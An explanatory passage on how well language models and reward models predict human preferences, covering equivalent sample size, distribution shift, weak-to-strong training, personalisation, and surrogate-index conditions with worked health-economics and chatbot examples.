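Another way to judge a language model is to ask how much human data it can replace. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, call this its equivalent sample size. They train an ordinary statistical model on the answers of more and more people, until its predictions for other people are at least as good as the language model's:

N* = the smallest N for which error(model trained on N people) ≤ error(language model).

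To estimate the error at each N, they split a survey into blocks of N people, train on each block in turn, test on everyone else, and average the results.

One test of this method used GPT-4 and a large American household survey. GPT-4 predicted four facts about each person from a description that included details such as age, job, education and religion. Its training data ended in April 2023 and the survey data came out in October 2024, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The table gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the equivalent sample size. Where it shows a range, the two figures come from two statistical models.

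| Fact about the person | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Owns or rents a home | 24% wrong | 590–676 people |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 41–59 people |
| Hourly wage | Typically off by $12.50 | 17–20 people |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 person |

GPT-4 was about equally accurate on home ownership and smoking, but its knowledge was worth hundreds of survey responses for home ownership and possibly none for smoking. This is probably because most people don't smoke, so a model that always predicts "non-smoker" is right most of the time.

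The measure depends on the statistical model used for comparison, the wording of the prompt and the language model, so a newer language model could have quite different values. All four outcomes are facts about people's lives, so they don't establish how many responses a language model is worth for predicting a preference, such as which of two cover letters someone would rather send. A team would need some real choices to find that out.

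## What happens when people, prompts or times change

A team can collect some real choices about cover letters and measure how well a reward model predicts them. The model may be less accurate when the team uses it on other requests, from other people, in later months. The team's options then depend on which of these has changed.

### A new mix of cases or a new relation

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 100 pairs of coding answers and 100 pairs of cover letters. The model predicts 80% of people's choices about code and 60% of their choices about letters, so its overall accuracy is 70%. But 90% of the developer's users want letters, and the rest want code. If they judge both as the test raters did, the model's accuracy across all users is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62%. The accuracy is lower only because the mix of cases has changed. The same thing happens in health when economists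 fit a mapping equation to data from people awaiting a knee replacement and apply it to a trial of people with mild knee pain.

The relation between inputs and preferences can change too. For example, the raters may have liked enthusiastic letters, but applicants now choose the plainer of the same two letters because recruiters are tired of enthusiasm. In health, NICE's new value set changed the relation at once, because the same EQ-5D answers now lead to a different utility. In the notation used earlier, a new mix changes how often each *X* occurs, while a new relation changes E[Y | X].

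Reweighting can repair a new mix. The analyst counts each linking case with

weight = share of such cases among the new cases / their share in the linking data.

In the example, each pair of letters gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each pair of coding answers 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 62%, so the developer learns the right figure without asking anyone new. The developer can also use these weights in training, so that mistakes about letters add more to the loss. But weighting can't correct for a change in which answers people prefer. If applicants now prefer the plain letter, a recorded choice of the enthusiastic one is wrong for them, whatever its weight.

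If a variable is unrecorded, a change in the mix of patients can look like a change in the relation between pain score and utility. Suppose that among patients with a pain score of 12, those who work have an average utility of 0.55 and those who have retired have an average of 0.70. Half the patients in the linking data are retired, so the average at that score is 0.625. In the trial, 80% are retired, so the average is 0.67. If both datasets record who has retired, the analyst can reweight the linking data and get 0.67. If they don't, the same pain score goes with a higher utility in the trial, and the analyst has no basis for the weights.

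Reweighting also requires the linking cases to include every kind of case that occurs among the new ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives an example from robotics. People show a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, and it learns to avoid laptops when they wanted it to keep liquids away from electronics. Both rules fit every demonstration, so reweighting them can't show which rule is right, but adding a demonstration with a different device could.

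A policy also produces new kinds of answers during training. A later section covers this shift, and another covers comparability, the formal condition that the relation stays the same.

### Learning from a weaker judge

If people can't judge the new answers, for instance because the code is too complex, nobody can easily check whether the relation still holds. One response is weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker judge labels the answers as well as it can and a stronger model learns from those labels. The hope is that the stronger model already has enough information about good answers to learn the rule behind the labels without copying all the mistakes.

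Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023. Since they couldn't test it on a superhuman system, they used a small language model in place of the human judge and a larger one in place of the future system. The small model, or teacher, learns from correct labels and then labels new examples. The large model, or student, sees only the teacher's labels. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels and serves as the ceiling. Researchers often report how much of the gap the student closes:

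gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Students often beat their teachers, but mostly in tests that used the same kind of data throughout.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied teacher models that label unfamiliar data. They trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its teacher. Their remedy uses several teachers and learns during training which to rely on.

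### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Le, Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026). They used two model families, Llama and Qwen, and six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, a teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters trained on half of the training pairs with their original labels. It then labelled the other half, and a student with 8 billion parameters trained on those labels. They tested each student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in its category, which neither model had seen. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of Llama students after standard weak-to-strong training.

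| Trained on | Same dataset | Other datasets in the category |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | Anthropic Helpful 54.4%, UltraFeedback 68.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | HelpSteer3 68.9%, UltraFeedback 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.7% | HelpSteer3 70.3%, Anthropic Helpful 62.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 73.1% | PKU-SafeRLHF 92.7%, RAIL 88.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.8% | Anthropic Harmless 64.2%, RAIL 79.2% |
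| RAIL | 90.2% | Anthropic Harmless 71.1%, PKU-SafeRLHF 95.7% |

Some datasets are easier than others, so it is fairest to compare students tested on the same one. On Anthropic Helpful, the student trained on HelpSteer3 got 54.4%, hardly better than guessing, while the student trained on Anthropic Helpful itself got 72.6%. But training on a different dataset doesn't always hurt. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the students trained on the two other harmlessness datasets both beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

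The weak teachers caused only a small part of the losses. Across both families, students on an unfamiliar dataset were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a large model trained on that dataset's own labels. Large models trained on the original labels of a different dataset were 5.22 points behind, so the teachers' mistakes account for the other 1.15. Ordinary reward models therefore also have most of this loss when they are used on an unfamiliar dataset.

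The six datasets differ both in their mix of prompts and answers and in how the preference labels relate to them. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens and preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic Helpful's labels come from people choosing between two answers, HelpSteer3's from several people giving graded preferences, and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4. Le and colleagues can't tell how much each difference contributes. How strongly the judges favor longer answers is probably not the main difference, since the preferred answer was longer in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets.

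*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers some evidence that a reward model's accuracy depends partly on how well its training pairs cover the comparisons in the test. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. However, another reward model had relabelled the test pairs, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with people.

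### How a student can recover 1,537% of a gap

One student in the study by Le and colleagues recovered 1,537.5% of the accuracy gap between its teacher and the ceiling on PKU-SafeRLHF. The percentage is so large because the gap was only one of the 1,222 test pairs, or 0.08 points. The Qwen teacher was 87.97% accurate and the ceiling 88.05%. The student was 89.20% accurate, so it ranked 15 more pairs correctly than its teacher, which is roughly 1,500% of the gap.

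If the ceiling model had ranked two fewer pairs correctly, the same student's recovery ratio would have been about −1,500%. Accuracy varied between training runs by more than 0.4 points, about five times the gap, so even the sign of the ratio was largely due to chance.

The plain accuracies are much more useful than the ratio, which also didn't predict how students would do on other datasets. On Anthropic Harmless, this student was slightly less accurate than its teacher (63.2% against 63.6%). A student trained by another method had an even higher ratio on PKU-SafeRLHF, 4,200%, but got only 55.1% on Anthropic Harmless.

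### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset damages what the student already knows. A pretrained language model's hidden representations contain a lot of information that could help it judge answers of many kinds. Training on HelpSteer3 may replace some of this with features that matter only in HelpSteer3. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps an untouched copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty to the loss:

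loss = preference loss + λ × distance between the student's and the copy's representations.

The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' last-layer representations of the answers' tokens. With a large λ, the student can barely learn the new task, and a small value (0.0001) worked best in the experiments.

With anchoring, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback. It also did better on HelpSteer3 itself. When choosing among four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, the anchored student picked the best one 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% without anchoring. Training took about 14% longer with anchoring.

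On average, anchoring reduced the shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points. It removed most of the 1.15 points due to the teachers' mistakes, but left the 5.22 points due to the change of dataset.

Anchoring sometimes lowered scores. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 got 59.4% on Anthropic Helpful without it, about the same as its teacher, and 56.8% with it. Other values of λ and other layers didn't fix this. Even the large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels got only 58.4%, less than the small teacher. This suggests that the two datasets partly reflect different preferences. If so, a student needs labels from the new dataset, however well it preserves what it learned before. In a few other cases, such as Llama trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3, the anchored student beat its teacher but did worse than the ordinary student.

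### Countries and groups that gave no data

The PRISM dataset contains ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries and records who gave each one, so researchers can test reward models on particular groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested the public Tülu 3 reward model on participants from seven countries. The model predicted 68.8% of the Canadians' choices and 66.2% of the Australians', but only 51.6% of the Mexicans'. For Chile, South Africa, Israel and New Zealand, it predicted between 61% and 64%.

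Training Tülu further on choices from each country barely helped, raising its average accuracy from 62.6% to 62.9% and its accuracy for Mexico from 51.6% to 52.2%. An older and smaller reward model also started at 51.6% for Mexico but reached 60.9% after the same kind of training, so the Mexican participants' choices weren't simply random.

These comparisons between countries are rough. The researchers included countries with more than 20 participants and kept only 15% of them for testing, so some figures may depend on very few people. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so countries can differ in their mix of topics as well as their tastes. All the conversations were in English, so the results may not reflect what people in Mexico or Chile prefer in Spanish.

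Research on predicting survey answers provides a cleaner test of how models perform on countries missing from their training data. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven language models on data from 46 countries to predict what share of a country's people would choose each answer in the World Values Survey. The table shows how similar one model's predictions were to the real answers, where 1 means identical.

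| Countries | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | | 0.777 |
| Eight African countries, not used in training | 0.881 | 0.783 |
| Eleven middle-income countries, not used in training | 0.890 | 0.784 |

This model (Llama 3 8B Instruct) did much worse on new questions than on old ones, but it did no worse on new questions in new countries than in familiar ones. Three other models showed the same pattern. The remaining three, based on DeepSeek's models, did about as well on new questions as on old ones in the new countries.

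Cao and colleagues also gave the models the name of a random wrong country. For the African countries and familiar questions, this lowered the similarity only from 0.881 to 0.826, while the untrained model had reached 0.650 with the right name. So the model mostly learned how people in general answer these questions, which helps with unseen countries if they are fairly typical. All seven models predicted smaller differences between countries than really exist.

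New questions aren't always a serious obstacle. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models on one family of American surveys. Their errors were 32% to 46% smaller than those of the best alternatives on new topics, and 39% to 42% smaller on a different survey family. However, both families cover the same national population.

### Individuals who gave no data

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can use age, gender, race and education to predict the ratings of people it has never seen, as it could if tastes depended strongly on these traits. The data were 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who judged, for instance, how offensive a comment or how polite an email was. The models had the same architecture as a scalar reward model. Demographic details added almost nothing to the text alone when the models predicted ratings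 by new people. They improved predictions a little for people in the training data, where an ID number for each person helped much more.

The small improvement for familiar people came mainly from those whose combination of details was unique in the data. If only one rater is a 40-to-44-year-old Hispanic woman with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about the group.

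*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) seems more encouraging. The study left several groups, including Brazilians and people over 50, out of the training data and found that its model predicted their judgements of offensiveness about as well as those of other groups, though with worse calibration. The two results are compatible, because a model that gets little from demographic details will do about equally well for groups it has and hasn't seen.

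Past choices could reveal more about a person than demographics do. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's reward model into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation.

One study fitted a model with a shared part and a personal part to 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers, with a median of 225 pairs per user. A public reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. The shared part raised accuracy by about 3 points, and adding the personal part changed it by −0.07 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

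When fitted to 140 of the users and tested on the other 60, the shared part beat the public model by 2.9 points, so it worked about as well for people who had given no data as for those who had. Learning a personal part from 5 of a new user's choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 choices brought no gain.

To test whether the method could find personal tastes, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that the method can find a strong taste with that much data per person, though it could still miss weak or complicated ones. Their study also casts doubt on some earlier evidence for personalisation, because the developers of LoRe, the method it builds on, told them that a data-processing bug had affected LoRe's published accuracies.

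*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a method that trains a model to adapt quickly to new users. But its "unseen" users each supply a few choices before the test, so the results don't apply to people who gave no data.

Asking people what they want may work better than inferring it. In *Personalized RewardBench*, reward models given no information about the user picked the right answer up to 70–75% of the time, because personal preferences overlap with general ones, such as clear structure. A judge given the user's own criteria picked it 98–99% of the time. Those criteria also determined which answer counted as right, so 98–99% is close to a best case.

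### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries in September 2025, about two years after their first ratings. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. This figure probably overstates stability somewhat, because people who see their own earlier statement may be inclined to stand by it. Personalised guidance was the only wish that became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

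The researchers also tested whether the old ratings were still useful for training. Each participant wrote a prompt and picked the best of four anonymous answers:

| Model | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Trained on the 2023 ratings, with a personal component | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings pooled | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Model with a description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% |

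Preferences that were two years old still improved the answers, and most of the improvement came from ratings pooled across people, as in the study by Eldagla and colleagues. But the trained models wrote longer answers, and each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage, so part of what lasted was a general preference for longer answers.

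The topics people raise may change even if their preferences are stable. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in new conversations with the four models. It tended to raise perennial subjects such as universal basic income and remote work. The real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended.

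## Conditions under which a prediction can replace the missing answer

An analyst without people's answers can't measure how accurate the predictions are for the new cases, but can still state exactly what must be true for them to support a decision. Most decisions compare two options, such as a drug with a placebo or a new chatbot with the old one. For these comparisons, the predictions must get the average difference between the options right, and errors about individual people do no harm if they cancel out in that average.

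In the linking data for the health form with a single question about pain, patients with a pain score of 4 had an average utility of 0.81, and patients with a score of 12 averaged 0.61. A new trial might randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo and record only their pain scores.

| | Pain score 4 | Pain score 12 | Average predicted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% of patients | 30% of patients | 0.70 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.61 = 0.75 |
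| Placebo | 40% of patients | 60% of patients | 0.40 × 0.81 + 0.60 × 0.61 = 0.69 |

The predicted gain is 0.06. If three conditions hold, this is also the real gain, apart from sampling error.

### Surrogacy, comparability and overlap

Earlier sections used *X* for all the information shared by the linking data and the new cases. This section splits that information into *S*, which the intervention can change (such as the pain score), and *X*, which was fixed before it (such as age). *W* is the intervention (1 for the drug, 0 for the placebo), *D* is the dataset a patient belongs to, and *Y* is still the target preference. ⊥ means "is independent of".

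| Condition | In symbols | In the knee trial |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | Y ⊥ W, given S and X | Among patients of the same age with the same pain score, utilities are the same on the drug as on placebo |
| Comparability | Y ⊥ D, given S and X | Among patients of the same age with the same pain score, utilities are the same in the trial as in the linking data |
| Overlap | Pr(D = linking, given S = s and X = x) > 0 for every s and x in the trial | The linking data cover every combination of age and pain score that occurs in the trial |

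*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as forms of invariance. Surrogacy requires the relation between *S* and *Y* to be the same in the treated and untreated groups, and comparability requires it to be the same in both studies. An analyst who wants only the average effect needs only the conditional averages of *Y* to match, so that E[Y | W, S, X] = E[Y | S, X], and the same with *D* in place of *W*.

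### The identification theorem

Let f(s, x) be the average target preference in the linking data among cases with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*. The theorem says that, under the three conditions and random assignment,

effect on Y = E[f(S, X) | W = 1] − E[f(S, X) | W = 0],

where both averages are over the new cases. Everything on the right can be calculated without asking anyone new. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, proved it for economists who want to know a policy's long-term effects before the long term has passed. Persson and colleagues adapted it to companies that test products on a language model, with the model's simulated answer as *S*. Applied to the knee trial, the proof has five steps.

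1. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start. The average utility that patients of a given age would have on the drug is therefore the average among those who took it, E[Y | X, W = 1].
2. That average can be calculated in two stages, first at each pain score and then across the scores that patients on the drug had: E[ E[Y | S, X, W = 1] | X, W = 1 ].
3. Surrogacy removes *W* from the inner average, because patients with the same score and age have the same average utility on the drug as on placebo. This leaves E[Y | S, X].
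4. Comparability allows the analyst to take this inner average from the linking data, where it is f(S, X). Overlap ensures that the linking data have a value of f for every score and age in the trial.
5. The same steps give the average for placebo. Averaging over ages and subtracting one group from the other gives the effect.

Persson and colleagues also require the simulated people to have the same mix of characteristics as the real ones, and the model, prompt and settings to stay the same.

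In their version, the people in the linking data were themselves randomly assigned to the two options. Their answers are already enough to estimate the effect, so the language model can do little more than make the estimate more precise. The theorem is much more useful if a company learns f from old interventions and applies it to a new one. Surrogacy and comparability then have to hold for the new intervention too. The linking data in Athey and colleagues' study don't record the intervention, which is closer to most mapping studies.

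### Why predictions needn't equal human answers

If every simulated answer were identical to the answer the person would have given, surrogacy and comparability would hold automatically, because someone who already knows *Y* can't learn more about it from *W* or *D*. Both conditions can also hold when the answers differ. For example, a pain score of 12 isn't a utility, but it can still yield the right effect once f has converted it. In one of Persson and colleagues' simulations, the real effect was 0.30, but the difference between the model's raw answers was 0.75 because they were on another scale. After conversion, which Persson and colleagues call calibration, the average estimate was 0.2994.

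Under a weaker kind of equality, the model's answers have the same distribution as people's but need not match them person by person. Persson and colleagues call their conditions weaker than this too. Those conditions are less demanding in practice, but equal distributions don't guarantee surrogacy. Suppose 50% of people like version A of a product and 70% like version B, and a language model's simulated people like them at the same rates, but which simulated people like each version is random. The raw difference in simulated answers is 20 points, which is correct. But a single simulated "yes" is only weak evidence of the version's popularity, so knowing the version still helps to predict whether a real person likes it, and surrogacy fails. With half the people assigned to each version, calibration on single answers gives an effect of only 0.8 points.

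This can be fixed by asking the model many times about each case and using the average answer as *S*. In this example, the average settles at 50% for A and 70% for B, which is all the information the version contains. Persson and colleagues simulated a case with very noisy answers and a real effect of 0.30. The calibrated estimate was about 0.02 with one answer per case and 0.28 with 200.

### A proxy that rises while the preference falls

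Suppose people value content in a chatbot's answer and dislike padding, so that their preference is 2 × content − length. In the data used to link length to preference, every answer's content equals its length, so length predicts preference perfectly. For example, an answer of length 3 has a true preference of 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. If a new system adds one unit of length and no content to an answer, the predicted preference rises by 1 but the true preference falls by 1.

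| | Content | Length | Proxy (length) | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New system | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The proxy rises by 1, but the true preference falls by 1. Surrogacy fails here because an answer of length 4 is worth 4 if the old system wrote it but only 2 if the new one did.

The obvious repair is a proxy that also reads the content. Surrogacy then holds, since content and length together determine the preference, but overlap fails. No answer in the linking data has a content of 3 and a length of 4, and the formula

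a × content + (1 − a) × length

fits the data perfectly for every value of *a*. With *a* = 0 the new system gains 1, and with *a* = 2 it loses 1. The developer needs ratings of some answers in which content and length differ.

Athey and colleagues describe a similar case in advertising. If past adverts were informative, clicks predicted purchases, but a clickbait advert gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Athey and colleagues suggest adding a second measure that clickbait is less likely to raise, such as time spent on the seller's website. More measures generally make surrogacy more plausible, but they also make overlap harder to achieve, because the linking data have to cover more combinations.

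In medicine, such a reversal is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment is harmful overall. In the standard example, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths from arrhythmia. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that interim results showed 3.6 times as many of these deaths on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, as on placebo.

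*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting the danger. One is whether the treatment might do harm that the surrogate doesn't measure, as when a painkiller causes nausea and the form covers only pain. Another is whether the surrogate and the outcome are correlated only because of a third factor, as length and preference were because of content.

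The prediction can still mislead if the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those who benefit from the change. Suppose answer length is the surrogate, and making answers one unit longer raises preference by 1 unit among beginners, who are 75% of users, and lowers it by 1 unit among experts. Lengthening everyone's answers by one unit then raises average preference by 0.5. But a system that lengthens answers by one unit only for experts raises average length by 0.25 and lowers average preference by 0.25. Length therefore predicts the wrong direction for preference, even though its average effect on preference is positive. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that a positive causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome doesn't rule out the paradox.

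Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogate, because hidden factors may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses. For example, an app might send reminders to half of its users. Among people who open it ten times a week, those with reminders include some who would otherwise have opened it only five times, while those without reminders are all keen users. The group with reminders is therefore less likely to stay, and an analyst who predicts retention from use alone will overestimate how much the reminders improve it.

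The surrogacy condition comes from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. He defined a surrogate as an endpoint that gives a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true endpoint, such as the occurrence of a disease. To make this definition workable, he required the rate of the true endpoint to be independent of the treatment once the surrogate's history is known. Molenberghs (2002) points out that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and are equivalent to his definition only for endpoints with two possible values. The criteria also don't cover a second dataset. Athey and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody in this literature had stated comparability before, although anyone who applies the relation between surrogate and true endpoint from one study to another has to assume it.

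### When the relation changes or cases are missing

Comparability can fail while surrogacy holds. In the one-question example, the average utilities were higher in the later survey of the public, at 0.83 for a pain score of 4 and 0.69 for a score of 12. If the decision should use the later values, the drug's gain is 0.30 × (0.83 − 0.69) = 0.042, and an equation fitted to the old values overstates it by more than 40%. The pain score still captures the whole effect of the drug, but the equation converts that score to utility using outdated values.

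A change that raised both averages equally would leave the gain unchanged. Comparability therefore matters for the effect only to the extent that the relation changes by a different amount at scores more common on the drug than at scores more common on placebo.

Overlap fails if the trial includes patients with a pain score of 20, since the linking data stop at 12. The straight line from the section on mapping gives them a utility of 0.41, so a drug that lowers their score to 12 seems to add 0.20. If nearly everyone with a score of 20 has severe pain, their utility is close to 0.30 and the gain is about 0.31. The linking data can't show which gain is right, because the analyst only assumed that the relationship stays straight above 12.

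### Two worlds with the same data

The data may not show whether surrogacy and comparability hold. Suppose that people's preference for an answer equals its length in one possible world and 2 × content − length in another. If the linking data contain only answers whose content equals their length, the texts and ratings are the same in both worlds. The developer then collects answers from a new system that have one more unit of length but no more content. These texts are also the same in both worlds, and only the ratings that nobody collected differ. The new system is better by 1 in the first world and worse by 1 in the second.

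The recorded data are the same in both worlds, so any analysis of them gives the same result, although the true value is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second. An estimate of +1 is off by 2 in the second world. An estimate of 0 is off by 1 in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. A larger reward model or a million more answers with equal content and length wouldn't help.

The problem remains even with full overlap. Suppose the knee trial and the linking data cover the same pain scores and ages. In one world the drug has no side effects, and in the other it causes nausea that lowers utility by 0.08. The trial recorded only pain, so its data are the same in both worlds, but the drug's real effect is 0.06 in the first and −0.02 in the second. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that when one dataset lacks the target preference and the other lacks the intervention,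 random assignment, surrogacy and comparability together have no testable implications apart from their overlap conditions. If the outcome can take any value, dropping either surrogacy or comparability leaves every effect size possible.

The argument applies only to what can be learned from the recorded data. Other evidence can still make one world much more likely than the other. For example, doctors may know from other trials that the drug causes nausea, and a developer who reads 50 of the new answers may notice the padding.

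### What bounds and past interventions can deliver

An analyst who can't defend surrogacy may still be able to defend a limit on the resulting error. Suppose placebo patients have the same utilities as linking patients with the same pain score, and doctors are confident that the drug's side effects and other benefits change utility by at most 0.05 in either direction. If the predicted gain is 0.06, the real gain is between 0.01 and 0.11. The drug helps anywhere in that range, but a health service would still want to know whether it adds 0.01 or 0.11.

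A similar calculation bounds the error from a failure of comparability. If surrogacy holds but the average utility at each pain score may differ from the linking data by up to 0.05, the worst case is an error of +0.05 at one score and −0.05 at the other. The drug changes the share of patients at each score by 30 percentage points, so the estimated gain could be off by up to 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the true gain is between 0.03 and 0.09. Athey and colleagues derive general versions of both bounds. If a drug barely changes the pain score, failures of comparability can distort the result only slightly, but failures of surrogacy can still distort it a lot.

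Sometimes a prediction only needs to get the direction of an effect right. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Within both the treated and untreated groups, people with a higher surrogate must be at least as likely to have a good outcome. The treatment must not shift the surrogate downwards anywhere in its range. And at each level of the surrogate, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. The padded answers fail the last condition, because an answer of length 4 from the new system is worth less than one from the old system. This condition is weaker than surrogacy, but checking it for a new intervention still requires the missing answers.

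When an outcome has natural limits, they bound the effect without any further assumption, but the bounds can be very wide. Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme in Riverside, California, that had raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They hid Riverside's long-term results and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, using three other Californian sites as linking data. Their estimate was 6.1 points, while assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7. Without assuming surrogacy, the same data allowed any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points, and without assuming comparability, the range was −7.6 to 19.4. The accurate estimate depended almost entirely on assumptions that the analysts could check only because they had the hidden results.

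When they checked, surrogacy looked reasonable with six quarters of records. With only three, trained people still did better than predicted from their records. Comparability failed the test even with six quarters, yet the estimate was close. A difference between the sites that affected trained and untrained people alike would explain this, because it would cancel out. The example concerns jobs rather than preferences, but it shows that an estimate can be close even when a condition is violated.

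Athey and colleagues propose a "library" of proxies that have matched the true effects of many past interventions. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops statistical methods for judging a proxy this way across several trials. A developer could do the same with, say, twenty past changes to a chatbot, comparing the gain the reward model predicted for each with the gain people reported. This tests whether the reward model predicts the effects of changes, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* quotes Fleming and DeMets's warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and observes that candidate surrogates in medicine usually predict individual patients' outcomes acceptably but much more rarely predict the effects of treatments.

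Such a record of past interventions supports a new one only if the new one resembles them. Persson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training a language model to stand in for users. A general-purpose model is unlikely to satisfy surrogacy unless it happens to capture both how users behave and how the change will affect them. Training on a product's ordinary logs makes the model's answers more like those of users but provides little information about the effects of changes. Surrogacy is most plausible when the model is trained on past experiments that recorded who saw which version, and the new change is similar to the ones tested.

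### The test on Upworthy headlines

Persson and colleagues tested their method on experiments by Upworthy, a website that between 2013 and 2015 showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real readers, question headlines lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to predict each headline's click-through rate ten times, and averaged its answers.

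| Estimate | Effect of a question (percentage points) | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw model answers | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibrated with linear regression | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two methods, which can fit curves, bring the estimate within sampling error of the human effect, which the paper describes as closing the gap. About a third of the effect is still missing, and 417 tests are too few to tell whether this is due to chance. The estimates are clearly noisy, since the boosted trees gave about −0.10 when the researchers averaged five answers per headline and −0.072 when they averaged ten, even though more answers should help.

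The experiment is also an easier case than the one where a company would most want to use the method. The researchers learned the calibration from other Upworthy tests of the same period, which included headlines written as questions and as statements. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can improve a language model's estimate of a familiar kind of change, but it doesn't test a kind of headline that no reader had seen.

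Persson and colleagues also propose a test that can show surrogacy to be false when human answers to past interventions exist. If surrogacy holds, the average of the calibrated predictions should equal the average human answer in each group:

E[Y | W = w] = E[f(S, X) | W = w], for w = 0 and w = 1.

To apply it, they calibrated on the first 80% of the tests by date and compared predictions with clicks in the last 20%. Linear regression failed, with an average error of 0.20 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors. The random forest and the boosted trees passed, with average errors of 0.079 and 0.070 points, but passing means little here because these errors are more than half the size of the human effect. Failing doesn't prove that surrogacy is false either, because the researchers pooled the two groups of headlines. A general change in how often people clicked would therefore also produce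 an error, even though it would cancel out of the effect. Running the test separately for questions and statements, as the formula requires, would be more informative. Even then, passing on every past intervention would not guarantee that a proxy passes on the next one.

Their other tool addresses overlap. If the outcome always lies between −*B* and *B*, the calibrated effect in the new data can differ from the calibrated effect in the linking data by at most

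2B × (TV₀ + TV₁).

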